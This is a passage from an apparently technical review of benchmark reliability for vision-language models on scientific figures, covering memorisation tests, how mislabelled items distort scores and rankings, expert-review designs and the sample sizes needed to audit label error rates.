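To look for memorisation, Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence in its answers to the original questions and to paraphrases of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence averaged 0.0118 higher with the original wording for the old MMBench and 0.0060 higher for the new items. Both differences were statistically significant.

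The second number is a problem for the method because Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorised the new questions. It came out in early 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that wrote the questions, came out that December. Yet Qwen was still slightly more confident with their original wording, so about half of the difference for the old MMBench may have nothing to do with memorisation. Liu and colleagues treat the test as an indirect signal and tried it on only one model.

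Recent upload dates don't guarantee new images, either. One example item shows the glass pyramid at the Louvre, which any model's training data will have included from many angles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that updates can't remove memory of common objects and scenes.

Six models ranked similarly by average score on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the order at the top depended on how Liu and colleagues built the set. Qwen2.5-VL beat the newer Qwen3-VL by 2.7 points on the main version. When they used Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL instead of GPT-5 Mini to describe the tasks and collect the images, Qwen3-VL won by 2.5 points. With only six models, the correlation is reassuring only about large differences.

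### Fast renewal, slow checking or secrecy

Frequent renewal leaves less time for developers to train on the questions, but also less for experts to check them. LiveXiv's planned monthly batches have some 16,300 questions each. At three minutes per question, checking a full batch would take about 820 hours, or a month's work for five people working full time. Small fields also run out of new papers. When Shabtay and colleagues collected version 2, some biology papers turned up again, and removing the repeats left 184 figure questions in the cell behaviour category, down from 840.

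LiveClin takes the opposite approach. Wang and colleagues had 239 physicians spend 1,772 hours reviewing one edition, whose source reports were at least seven months old at release. With a fixed set, unlike on either of these schedules, users can report errors for years and the builders can correct them. A monthly set may be obsolete before anyone has found its worst items.

The alternative is to keep the test private. Shabtay and colleagues give the example of the Seal leaderboards, which test language models on private questions. A private set can stay the same for years, so scores remain comparable without a formula and experts have time to check each label. Most figure sets are public. *SciFigQual-Bench* published its test figures and their reference scores so that others could reproduce its results, and it warns against treating those figures as a permanently hidden test.

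Secrecy protects only the questions. The yeast paper is still public, so a model may have trained on its text and plot even if nobody outside the testing team has seen the question. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers also means sending the questions to that company, which has to promise not to keep them. Outsiders can't look for wrong labels in a secret set, so they have to trust the builder's checks.

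A builder can avoid some of these weaknesses by writing private items from recent papers, taking several months to have experts check them, and publishing each batch after retiring it. Outsiders can then audit the old labels while the current items stay hidden. The builder still has to compare the new batch with the old one, but can do so by keeping some hidden items in both.

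## What do wrong labels do to scores and rankings?

An item can have the wrong label even if it is new, private and impossible to answer without its figure. The effect on scores and rankings depends on how many labels are wrong and how often a model's answers match the wrong labels.

### From true accuracy to observed accuracy

Let e be the share of items with a wrong label, and a the model's accuracy on the sound items. Let g be how often the model gives the labelled answer on the mislabelled items. The sound items make up 1 − e of the set, so

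observed accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × g

Suppose the mutant's curve in the yeast figure levels off at 20 hours but the label is 28. A model that reads the curve correctly loses the point, and a model that misreads it as 28 gains one. Here are some invented models on a set where 10% of the labels are wrong:

| Model | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Gives the wrong label (g) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
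| Strong | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Weaker, few shared mistakes | 90% | 5% | 81.5% |
| Weaker, many shared mistakes | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Weaker, most mistakes shared | 90% | 70% | 88% |

If both models have the same g, the strong model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. If the weaker model repeats half of the label writer's mistakes, the lead disappears, and if it repeats 70% of them, the order reverses. The weaker model overtakes when its advantage in g is more than (1 − e)/e times its deficit in a. This factor is nine at an error rate of 10% and four at 20%. At 10%, the weaker model therefore needs a 45-point advantage in g to make up a 5-point deficit in a.

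Random label errors shrink the score gaps between models without changing their expected order. Suppose each item has k options, one of them correct, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the others. A model with true accuracy a then matches a wrong label with probability g = (1 − a)/(k − 1). If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the gap between two models shrinks by a fraction e × k/(k − 1). At an error rate of 10%, the gap shrinks by 13% for four options and by 20% for a choice between "supported" and "contradicted".

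*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows formally that a flawless classifier still has the highest expected score under two conditions: the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, and every true answer keeps its own label more often than any other answer receives it. The first condition probably fails when a model writes the labels, because some figures are easier to misread than others, both for that model and for the models being tested.

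A reader who answers every item correctly scores 1 − e, or 90% in this example, so a higher score is a warning sign. A model that scores 95% must match at least half of the wrong labels, either because it shares the label writer's mistakes or because it trained on the items.

### How often models repeat the label's mistake

Models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option text questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed an exam-style law question chose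 the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These rates are higher than g because they leave out the cases where the second model gets the answer right. If a model misreads half of the figures that the label writer misread, and makes the same mistake as the label writer in 60% of the ones it misreads, g is 30%. If it makes the same mistake in 87% of them, g is about 44%.

Having several models vote on the label doesn't solve the problem. In the Colombian test, the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the majority answer was wrong even though at least one model was right.

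Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the labels. This raised the scores of weaker models, especially some from the labeller's company, because they got credit for repeating the labeller's mistakes. It lowered the scores of stronger models, which lost a point whenever they were right and the labeller was wrong. A machine-labelled set may therefore be least fair to models stronger than the labeller.

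The closest match to the g in the formula comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*. They had seven models write text questions with answers and then take one another's tests, and they expressed each score relative to the average of all seven. A model's relative score was on average 0.10 higher on its own mathematics test than on one written by people, and 0.06 higher on its own test of language understanding. They then changed one part of the human-written tests at a time to find out why. Replacing only the labels with the model's own answers raised its relative score by 0.09 in mathematics and 0.05 in language understanding. Having the model reword the questions or choose their topics added at most 0.025 each. Most of the advantage therefore came from models repeating their own wrong answers.

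A model's advantage on a test it built can be large enough to decide a ranking. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), models built and graded their own translation tests, and every model came first on its own test. Part of that advantage comes from models scoring their own answers too highly, which a multiple-choice test avoids.

Models can also share mistakes with human labels, including on image tests. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test that asks whether a given object is in an image. In one part of the test, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models after relabelling. About half of these mistakes had previously counted as correct because the original label was also a wrong "yes". The rankings stayed roughly similar, although some models, such as InternVL2.5-8B, dropped to the bottom.

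A very high g can also expose a single model. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on about 21,000 text items from seven benchmarks and flagged 874 items that stronger models got wrong more often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4, summarising the verdicts of several strong models, judged 81% of these to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. In one, the preferred answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

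Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the wrong label on 78% of the detected label errors, compared with 38% for similar models. If 5% of a set's labels were wrong, that difference alone would raise its score by 2 points relative to theirs. Land and Bikel suggest that the model trained on overlapping data or that its developers tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but they can't tell which from its answers. Their method misses wrong labels that strong models also give as answers, so models may typically match wrong labels more than 38% of the time.

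### Hard items collect wrong labels

Wrong labels do more damage in sets that keep only the items models fail. Take an invented pool of 2,000 items in which 5% of the labels, or 100, are wrong. Strong models miss 95% of the mislabelled items and 10% of the sound ones. They therefore miss 95 mislabelled and 190 sound items, and a third of the "hard" set is mislabelled:

95 / (95 + 190) = 33%

As models improve, mislabelled items make up a larger share of the items they miss. If the models miss only 5% of the sound items, half of the items they miss are mislabelled; if they miss 2%, 71% are. The share is smaller when the models make the same mistakes as the labels. If they give the wrong label on half of the 100 mislabelled items, they miss only the other 50, and the share in the first example falls to 21%. The 50 items where they agree with the wrong label stay in the easy part of the pool,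 where they look like items the models got right.

Confident answers that score zero can help locate wrong labels. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, took its corrections from items that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. It warns that this method does not measure the error rate of the whole set, since the rate among failed items will be much higher.

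### An audit of hard image benchmarks

The most thorough measurement of this enrichment uses photographs, not scientific figures. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, such as a breed of dog. People in two separate projects had already relabeled all the images, so Guo could select "hard" ones in many ways and count how many had a wrong label. Guo selected them using 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and checked the pattern with 36 other models.

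| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Missed by one standard classifier | about 24% | 28% |
| Missed by at least 50 of 66 classifiers | 11.5% | 42% |
| Missed by all 66 | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the number of images kept halved, the error rate among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, only 11% had what a builder of a hard test wants, which is a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier named. The percentages depend on which project's relabelling is treated as correct. For 14% of the images, the two projects disagreed about whether the original label was right. Using the other project's labels, the rates in the first and last rows are 15.7% and 69%.

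Guo then audited a published benchmark, ImageNet-Hard. Its builders had kept 10,980 images that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 crops. About half are ImageNet photographs, and the rest include sketches and other renditions. The human relabelling showed that 32% of the ImageNet half had no correct label among the accepted answers. For the other half, one volunteer judged 200 images without seeing any model's output, reached a decision on 143, and found that 41% of those had a wrong label. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test, and adjusting for such misses raises the estimate to 57%. The error rate for the whole benchmark is about 36%, or 44% with the adjustment.

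For each of the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled, so nearly half of their apparent room for improvement was doubtful. People flagged the images in the ImageNet half. In the other half, an image was flagged only if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol called it mislabelled. Checked against the volunteer's answers, 84% of the two models' flags were right, but they caught only 65% of the label errors.

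Human checking can remove the excess of wrong labels that comes from selecting items models get wrong. ImageNet-A also began with photographs that a classifier got wrong, but annotators then selected those that clearly showed a single object. The same volunteer found 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. SciFIBench used a similar safeguard by having people review the questions before favouring those that models failed.

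Guo also has some evidence on questions about images, which are closer to figure questions. In VQA v2, ten people answered each question, and for 19% of the questions, fewer than half of those people gave the official answer. This share was typically 44% among the questions that a given vision-language model failed, and 66% among those that all six tested models failed. Such disagreement shows that the official answer is disputed, but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

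These rates should not be applied to a set of scientific figures, because many of ImageNet's classes look alike, and misreading an axis is a different kind of error. The enrichment requires only that models miss mislabelled items more often than correctly labelled ones. That should hold for figures too, unless the tested models share nearly all of the label writer's mistakes.

### Why a steady average is weak evidence

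Builders sometimes argue that their labels must be good because scores hardly change on a checked sample. The formula shows what such a change can reveal. If every wrong label disappears, a model's score moves from its observed accuracy to a, a change of

a − [(1 − e) × a + e × g] = e × (a − g)

The change is small if few labels are wrong or if a and g are close. For a model that guesses at random among four options, a and g are both about 25%, so its score would stay at about 25% even if half the labels were wrong.

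In the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, 4,767 photographs do show an ImageNet object. On these, the best model scored 64.3% with the original answers and 65.3% when only the classes found by human relabellers counted as correct. The scores are close even though relabelling changed the verdict on about 18% of the images. Of the answers first marked wrong, 26% became right, and of those first marked right, 13% became wrong. Another 697 photographs showed no ImageNet object at all, according to the relabellers, and the model still gave the official label on 50.8% of them. A g of 50% is therefore plausible, at least for a model trained on labels of the same kind.

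### LiveXiv's verified subset

Shabtay and colleagues called LiveXiv's pipeline robust because scores on 1,000 verified items differed from those on the full set by only about 2 points on average. Scores for some of the 17 models they tested in 2024 changed by more. On figures, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.1. The seven weakest models all scored lower on the verified items, and eight of the other ten scored higher. The top model, Claude Sonnet, gained 3.7 points on figures and 5.6 on tables. No model moved more than two places in the rankings.

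Removing random label errors should widen the gaps between models in roughly this way. But models scoring around 30% should also gain slightly, so it would not explain the losses. Chance or an unusual sample probably also played a part.

Claude's gain on figures gives a rough idea of how little the test can settle. Its score on the verified figure items was 79.6%. If the verified items are all sound and Claude's misreadings are random, its g is about 7%, and a gain of 3.7 points implies that 5% of the labels in the full set are wrong:

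e = 3.7 / (79.6 − 6.8) = 5%

If Claude instead matches half of the wrong labels, which is plausible because it approved them all, the same gain implies that 12.5% of the labels are wrong. Sampling error alone could shift the score by about 3.5 points either way, so the true rate could be close to zero or well above 12.5%.

A count of the items the checkers rejected would have been far more informative. They must have judged each item, but Shabtay and colleagues do not report that count. The published percentages fit 520 figure items and 314 table items, not 500 of each, so the checkers may have dropped some of the table items. If they left the faulty items in, the comparison is only between a set and a sample of that set, so it gives no information about the labels.

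### M2-Verify's ranking comparison

Ansari and colleagues ranked models on M2-Verify twice, once using only claims that experts had reviewed and once using the full test set. The rank correlation was 0.943 for general science and 0.899 for medicine, and they conclude that the test set reliably reflects expert judgement.

They do not state how many models they ranked, but the reported p-values of 0.005 and 0.015 both fit six. The formula for the rank correlation of n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, is

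ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

With six models, a rank correlation of 0.943 means that only two neighbours swapped places. A value of 0.899 is possible only if two models tie. Among the six general-purpose open models in the medical results, Pixtral-12B and InternVL3-8B tie at a macro-F1 of 69.6. The comparison therefore probably covered those six and left out the others, including both of OpenAI's models.

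Six models are very few, and their macro-F1 in general science ranged from 41.9 to 68.1, so almost any large sample of claims would have ranked them in much the same way. The medical result is a slightly better test, because five of the six models scored within about 2 points of one another.

The two sets of claims probably also overlap. The reviewed set had 1,295 claims across both subjects. If half were medical and all came from the test data, they would make up about a fifth of the roughly 3,190 medical test claims, and that fifth would appear in both sets. In general science, the overlap would be under 1%. Ansari and colleagues do not say whether they left out claims whose labels the experts disputed. If they kept those claims, the same label errors would affect both rankings.

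Even with more models and no overlap, a high correlation would show only that the sample resembles the full set, not that the labels are correct. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. They drew 100 of its 1,534 development examples at random, corrected every error they found, and reran 16 systems on both versions. Before correction, the ranking on the sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, which would have counted as evidence that the labels were correct by the standard used for M2-Verify. But the correlation between the sample rankings before and after correction was only 0.32. Systems moved by up to nine places, and one called CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

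BIRD is an extreme case, since Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of a related selection of its examples. Correcting a figure set with fewer wrong labels should cause smaller changes. Their method would also work for figures: correcting a random sample, scoring every model on the same items before and after, and reporting each model's change instead of the average.

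## What does an expert's approval show?

Correcting the labels in a sample helps only if the corrections are right. Builders often describe their sets as "human verified", which can refer to several kinds of work. In a label-hidden review, an expert answers the question without seeing the label, and the builder then compares the two. In a label-shown review, the expert sees the label and approves or rejects it. Experts may also correct a model's draft or write the item themselves.

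The yeast item's label is 28 hours, although the curve levels off at 20. An expert who can't see the label will probably answer 20, and the mismatch exposes the error. If the label is visible, the expert may trace the curve carefully, or may glance at the plot, find 28 plausible and approve it.

| What the expert does | Errors this can miss |
|---|---|
| Answers with the label hidden | A misreading that the expert and the label's writer share; a second option that is also right |
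| Approves or rejects a visible label | A wrong answer that looks plausible; a better answer that nobody proposed |
| Corrects a model's draft | Anything the draft left out; errors in parts that look finished |
| Writes the item | The expert's own mistakes, unless someone else checks them |

None of these replaces a no-image test, because an expert who has the figure may not notice that it was unnecessary.

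### Two reviews of M2-Verify

Ansari and colleagues used both label-hidden and label-shown review on M2-Verify, with different experts for each. In the label-hidden review, two experts independently judged each of 200 claims using the figure and caption. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim or refuted it, or that they could not tell. In the label-shown review, one expert judged each of 1,295 claims.

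| Review | What the percentage measures | General science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | How often two experts gave the same answer | 79.6% | 65.4% |
| Label shown | How often one expert agreed with the label | 79.2% | 84.9% |

Agreement in medicine was almost 20 points higher when experts could see the labels. Ansari and colleagues' explanation is that checking a label takes less mental effort than working out the answer. This is plausible, since a reader who knows a claim is supposed to be false can look for the detail that makes it false. The rival explanation is that experts defer to the label when a scan is hard to read.

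Part of the difference is simply arithmetic, because the two reviews measure different things. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each expert is right with probability p, independently of the other. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 65.4% corresponds to p = 78%, and 79.6% to p = 88%. So even if every medical label were right, a single expert working without the labels would match only about 78% of them. That leaves the increase from 78% to 84.9% to be explained.

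Experts approved 79.2% of the general science labels, whereas this calculation predicts 88%. Wrong labels could explain the gap. About 12% of the labels would have to be wrong if seeing them had no effect on the experts, and more if it made the experts more lenient. These estimates are rough because the two groups of experts may have differed in skill and the review with hidden labels allowed a third answer.

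Ansari and colleagues collected two expert answers for each of the 200 claims in the label-hidden review, but they do not report how often those answers matched the label. That would be the most useful number. They describe the 65.4% agreement between experts as a realistic human baseline, but it isn't comparable with a model's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judged 77.5% of the medical claims correctly, about the same as the estimated 78% for a single expert.

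### Does seeing the label sway the expert?

Other experiments show that suggestions can sway people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions changed the labels significantly, and models scored significantly higher when the assisted workers' labels were used as the reference answers. Suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. However, choosing a theme is a matter of interpretation, and these workers were not experts.

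Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the effect shrank with experience and disappeared among the most experienced readers. Nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false. When the AI's finding was false, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced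 readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones, though each group contributed only 30 such readings.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found that the match between people and task matters. Nine of the studies it reviewed found that people relied too much on automated advice, and four did not. In all four, domain experts did tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also had experts do such tasks, and their evidence of over-reliance was much weaker.

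The medical reviewers of M2-Verify probably fall in between. They had health degrees, but many may not have read scans for a living. Seeing the labels probably made their task easier and swayed some of their judgements.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would take claims that specialists have already confirmed as true and randomly assign other experts to see no label, the label "supported" or the label "refuted". These invented results show what each explanation predicts:

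| Label the experts see | Judge the claim supported, if a label only makes the task easier | Judge the claim supported, if the label sways them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| "Supported" | 85% | 85% |
| "Refuted" | 85% | 50% |

The first two rows are the same under both explanations, so comparing hidden labels with correct visible ones can't distinguish the two explanations. Experts also have to see some labels that the researchers know are wrong. For M2-Verify, researchers could easily make these by swapping "supported" and "refuted".

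Recording each expert's answer before and after the label appears would show which experts changed their minds. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 51 high-school students who looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the assisted session, the students committed to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and could then revise their own. A figure review could use the same screen design with little extra effort, and the first answer would serve as a review done with the label hidden.

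The design of the correction step also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong values than those who only had to flag it. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it. A builder could therefore have one person flag errors and another correct them, so that reporting an error doesn't create extra work for the person who reports it.

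### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins to choose between "supported" and "refuted" will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If the experts use two answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the 65.4% for medicine gives

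κ = (0.654 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.31

The 79.6% agreement for general science gives a kappa of 0.59 if chance agreement is 50%. But chance agreement depends on how often the experts choose each answer, and Ansari and colleagues report neither those frequencies nor a kappa. Even if half of the claims were true, the experts might have favoured one answer or often said that they could not tell.

| How often experts give each answer | Chance agreement | κ in medicine | κ in general science |
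|---|---|---|---|
| Supported 50%, refuted 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Supported 70%, refuted 30% | 58% | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Supported 45%, refuted 45%, can't tell 10% | 41.5% | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The published percentages are probably not corrected for chance, because Ansari and colleagues call them agreement rates and compare them directly with the percentages from the label-shown review. The percentages could still be kappas, since Ansari and colleagues describe the agreement in both subjects as "substantial", a common name for kappas between 0.61 and 0.80, and 0.654 and 0.796 would both fall in that range. If the percentages are uncorrected, "substantial" is too generous for medicine under any of the three assumptions in the table.

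How much experts appear to agree can depend heavily on the measure used. Baltay and colleagues had a radiologist and two trainees grade the 50 knee X-rays on a five-step scale without seeing the original labels. Their grades were within one step of each other 84.0% of the time, but their multi-rater kappa was only 0.18 for exact grades and 0.38 for the simpler question of whether the disease was present.

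Experts can share a mistake, so a high kappa does not prove that the labels are right. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same machine-written suggestion, because the suggestion can bias them all in the same direction.

### Who counts as an expert

The people who check figure sets have very different qualifications. For MuSciClaims, Lal and colleagues used graduate students with limited knowledge of the fields covered. *SciFigBench* used annotators trained for the task. For M2-Verify, Ansari and colleagues recruited 92 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and called them domain experts. The medical reviewers had graduate degrees in medicine, nursing or health sciences, and the others had graduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. On average, they had about 2,500 approved submissions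 on the platform.

This screening selects educated and experienced reviewers but doesn't match them to a specialty, so an engineer could qualify to judge a claim about quantum physics, or a nurse to judge a CT scan.

Whether a checker needs specialist knowledge depends on the claim. One claim in M2-Verify is that a quantity from a simulation of an unstable star starts above 10⁻⁶ and is below it after ten milliseconds. The physics is obscure, but anyone who can read the axes can check the claim. Another is that an X-ray shows part of a gastric balloon in the duodenum, the first section of the small intestine. A reader who can't tell the duodenum from the stomach on an X-ray can only guess or rely on the caption.

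A careful reader can find most faults in extraction and plotting, such as a caption from another panel, a missing legend, a misread axis, a reversed arrow or overlapping answer options. SciFigBench's annotators mainly had to check text, boxes and arrows, so a few hours of training was reasonable preparation. But it takes a specialist to judge whether a shadow is a lesion, whether two technical terms mean the same thing, or whether an observation justifies the paper's conclusion. Edited claims often need a specialist too, because a changed diagnosis may still fit the scan.

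An error analysis by Lal and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often specialist knowledge matters. Of 100 mistakes that OpenAI's o3 made on MuSciClaims, they attributed 27 to a lack of knowledge of the field, such as its usual ways of displaying data, and 46 to missing or misreading something in the figure or drawing the wrong inference from it. A careful non-specialist might have avoided many of the 46 but would probably have struggled with the 27. The true share that depends on specialist knowledge could be higher, because recognising a gap in that knowledge takes some expertise. The analysis also covers a model's errors rather than label errors.

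Even a specialist's knowledge is narrow. Lal and colleagues point out that an ecologist can't easily judge claims about cell biology. The Multimodal QUD audit avoids this problem by having authors judge questions about their own papers, but authors may be slow to see a fault in their own figure.

### How Sci-MMR uses experts

*Sci-MMR* reserves experts for work that needs them. Each task is a question whose answer depends on several observations, often from different figure panels. A model drafts a diagram of the source paper's argument, linking figures to observations and observations to conclusions. Experts then mark the part of the figure that supports each observation and rewrite the observation to state only what is visible. For the yeast figure, they might replace "heat stops the mutant from growing" with "the mutant's curve is flat after 20 hours". A model writes the question from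 the checked diagram, and experts review the finished task.

The process started with 800 papers. Software parsed 700 of them, produced usable argument diagrams for 475 and drew candidate tasks from 300. After automatic checks, 260 tasks reached the final review. The experts rejected 25, which left 235 tasks from 170 papers.

They also revised 90 of the 235, 21 of them substantially, so in total they rejected or changed 44% of the tasks that had passed every automatic check. Not all of these changes corrected wrong answers, but the reviewers clearly did more than approve finished work.

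Six experts, all with at least a master's degree in a relevant field, reviewed the tasks. One reviewer from the task's discipline and one senior reviewer checked each task without seeing each other's decisions. They disagreed on 24 tasks, which the other senior reviewer decided. There was apparently only one specialist per discipline, so the same physicist would have covered everything from seismology to particle physics.

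In *Sci-MMR*, the first two reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise 87% of the evidence statements (kappa 0.77) and 96% of the final answers (kappa 0.87). The second kappa looks high given that 211 of the 235 answers needed no change. If each reviewer accepted about 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.78, which is still strong agreement.

But both reviewers saw the same proposed answer, so their agreement is about whether it was acceptable and doesn't show that either would have reached it alone. Reviewing even a small sample with the labels hidden would have tested this. For tasks with nine panels on average, it would also have taken a lot of expert time, because the expert would have to work through the whole argument from the beginning.

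### When experts disagree

The right response depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them overlooked something, a third can resolve the disagreement, as in *Sci-MMR*. If the figure itself is ambiguous, discussion may produce a single label without making it more reliable. Baltay and colleagues' panel resolved disagreements by discussion, and they note that X-rays with the same set of initial grades could end up with different final grades.

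Another option is to drop the disputed items. This suits questions with unclear wording or a badly cropped figure, but it also removes hard items, much as an agreement filter does. In M2-Verify's label-hidden review, dropping disputed items would have removed about a third of the medical claims. It can also unbalance the set. The panel graded 23 of the 50 knee X-rays as indeterminate. Of the remaining 27, 21 showed the disease, so always answering "yes" would score 77.8%. Dropping the indeterminate images, which were the hardest cases, raised the panel's kappa for whether the disease was present from 0.38 to 0.52.

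A builder can instead accept several answers. This is fairest when all of them are defensible, such as "about 20 hours" and "between 18 and 24 hours" for the yeast plateau. *Sci-MMR* acknowledges that each of its argument diagrams is only one plausible reconstruction, so a model could justify the right conclusion with different evidence and lose credit. But accepting more answers makes guessing easier. If two of four options count as correct, a random guess has a 50% chance of being right, and an item that accepts both "supported" and "refuted" tests nothing.

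The last option is to keep the disputed items, publish each expert's answer and report scores under more than one treatment. Baltay and colleagues did this for the effect of AI assistance. When they used the original public labels, the students' accuracy rose with assistance from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. When the researchers counted the indeterminate images as all healthy or all diseased, the gain on those images wasn't significant either.

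The builder of a figure set could score every model with the disputed items excluded, with either answer accepted, and with each expert's answers as the labels. If the same model leads every time, the disagreement doesn't affect which model comes first. If the lead changes with the choice of expert, the set can't show which model is better.

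## How many items must experts check, and which ones?

Experts need to check different items depending on whether they want to estimate the share of wrong labels or correct them. An estimate requires a random sample, because the error rate among suspicious items is a poor guide to the rate in the whole set. To correct the set, experts have to find the wrong labels, and a random sample is a poor way to do that, since checking 300 of 10,000 items leaves about 97% of the wrong labels in place.

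### The size of a random sample

Li, Chen and colleagues found faults in 37 of 100 random ArXivQA items. The 95% interval for the fault rate in the whole set is about 28% to 47%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to show that the set has a serious problem, but not to tell whether a revised version with 30% faulty items is better.

To estimate an error rate near p to within d either way, a builder needs about

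n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

items. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 865 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 3,458. The size of the set hardly matters. With a small correction for sampling from a finite set, a builder with 10,000 items needs 796, and one with the 469,264 items of M2-Verify needs 863.

Finding no errors at all does not prove that there are none. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 still has a 4.9% chance of containing only correct ones:

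0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If experts check a sample of 300 items and find no errors, the error rate in the full set is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other error-free samples, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

These formulas assume that the builder fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who recalculates after every item and stops when the result looks good will report too low an error rate more often than expected at 95% confidence. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed intervals that remain valid however often the builder recalculates, and tested them by replaying audits of sets whose corrected labels they already had. On relabelled ImageNet photographs, reaching a margin of 2 points took a median of 1,539 reviews in random order, compared with about 748 for a fixed-size sample. Being able to stop at any time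 can therefore require more reviews, although on two of the other three sets their method needed fewer than a fixed-size sample because it also used predictions of which labels were wrong.

These intervals assume that the experts make no mistakes. Suppose a single expert wrongly rejects 5% of sound items and catches 80% of faulty ones. In a set with 10% faulty items, the expert will reject about 12.5%, which is close to the true rate. In a set with 1% faulty items, the expert will reject about 5.8%, and most of those rejections will be mistakes. Checking each item with one expert can therefore reveal that a set has many faulty items, but isn't enough to confirm that it has very few.

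### Errors that come in groups

Items made from the same figure, paper or template often share a fault. If a bad crop removes the legend from the yeast plot, every question that compares the two strains becomes unanswerable. Reviewers who open a paper to check one item tend to check its other items too. This saves reading time, but they learn little more from five items with the same fault than from one.

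Survey statisticians express the loss as a multiplier. If reviewers check m items per paper, and the correlation between faults in the same paper is ρ, the sample must be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation is 0 if faults in items from the same paper are independent, and 1 if the items from a paper are all right or all wrong together. With five items per paper and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, which raises the number of items to check from 865 to 1,557. LiveXiv has about 65 items per paper. If reviewers checked all of them for each paper they opened, the factor would be 13.8 at the same correlation.

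Checking several items per paper can still be worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a paper and three more to check each item. Checking one item per paper takes 13 minutes. Checking four takes 5.5 minutes per item, or the equivalent of 8.8 minutes after multiplying by 1.6 to account for the correlation between items from the same paper. With ten items per paper, the equivalent time rises to 11.2 minutes. About four items per paper is the best choice under these assumptions.

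A builder who draws single items at random from the whole set doesn't need the correction to estimate that set's own error rate. The builder does need it to forecast the error rate of next month's batch from the same pipeline, because those items will come from different papers. A random sample of 865 LiveXiv items would include three or four from each of its 250 papers, so it provides less evidence about new papers than 865 items from 865 papers would.

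The same problem affects model scores. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, cites a finding that error margins can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same question. Shrinking a tripled margin back to its original width would take nine times as much data.

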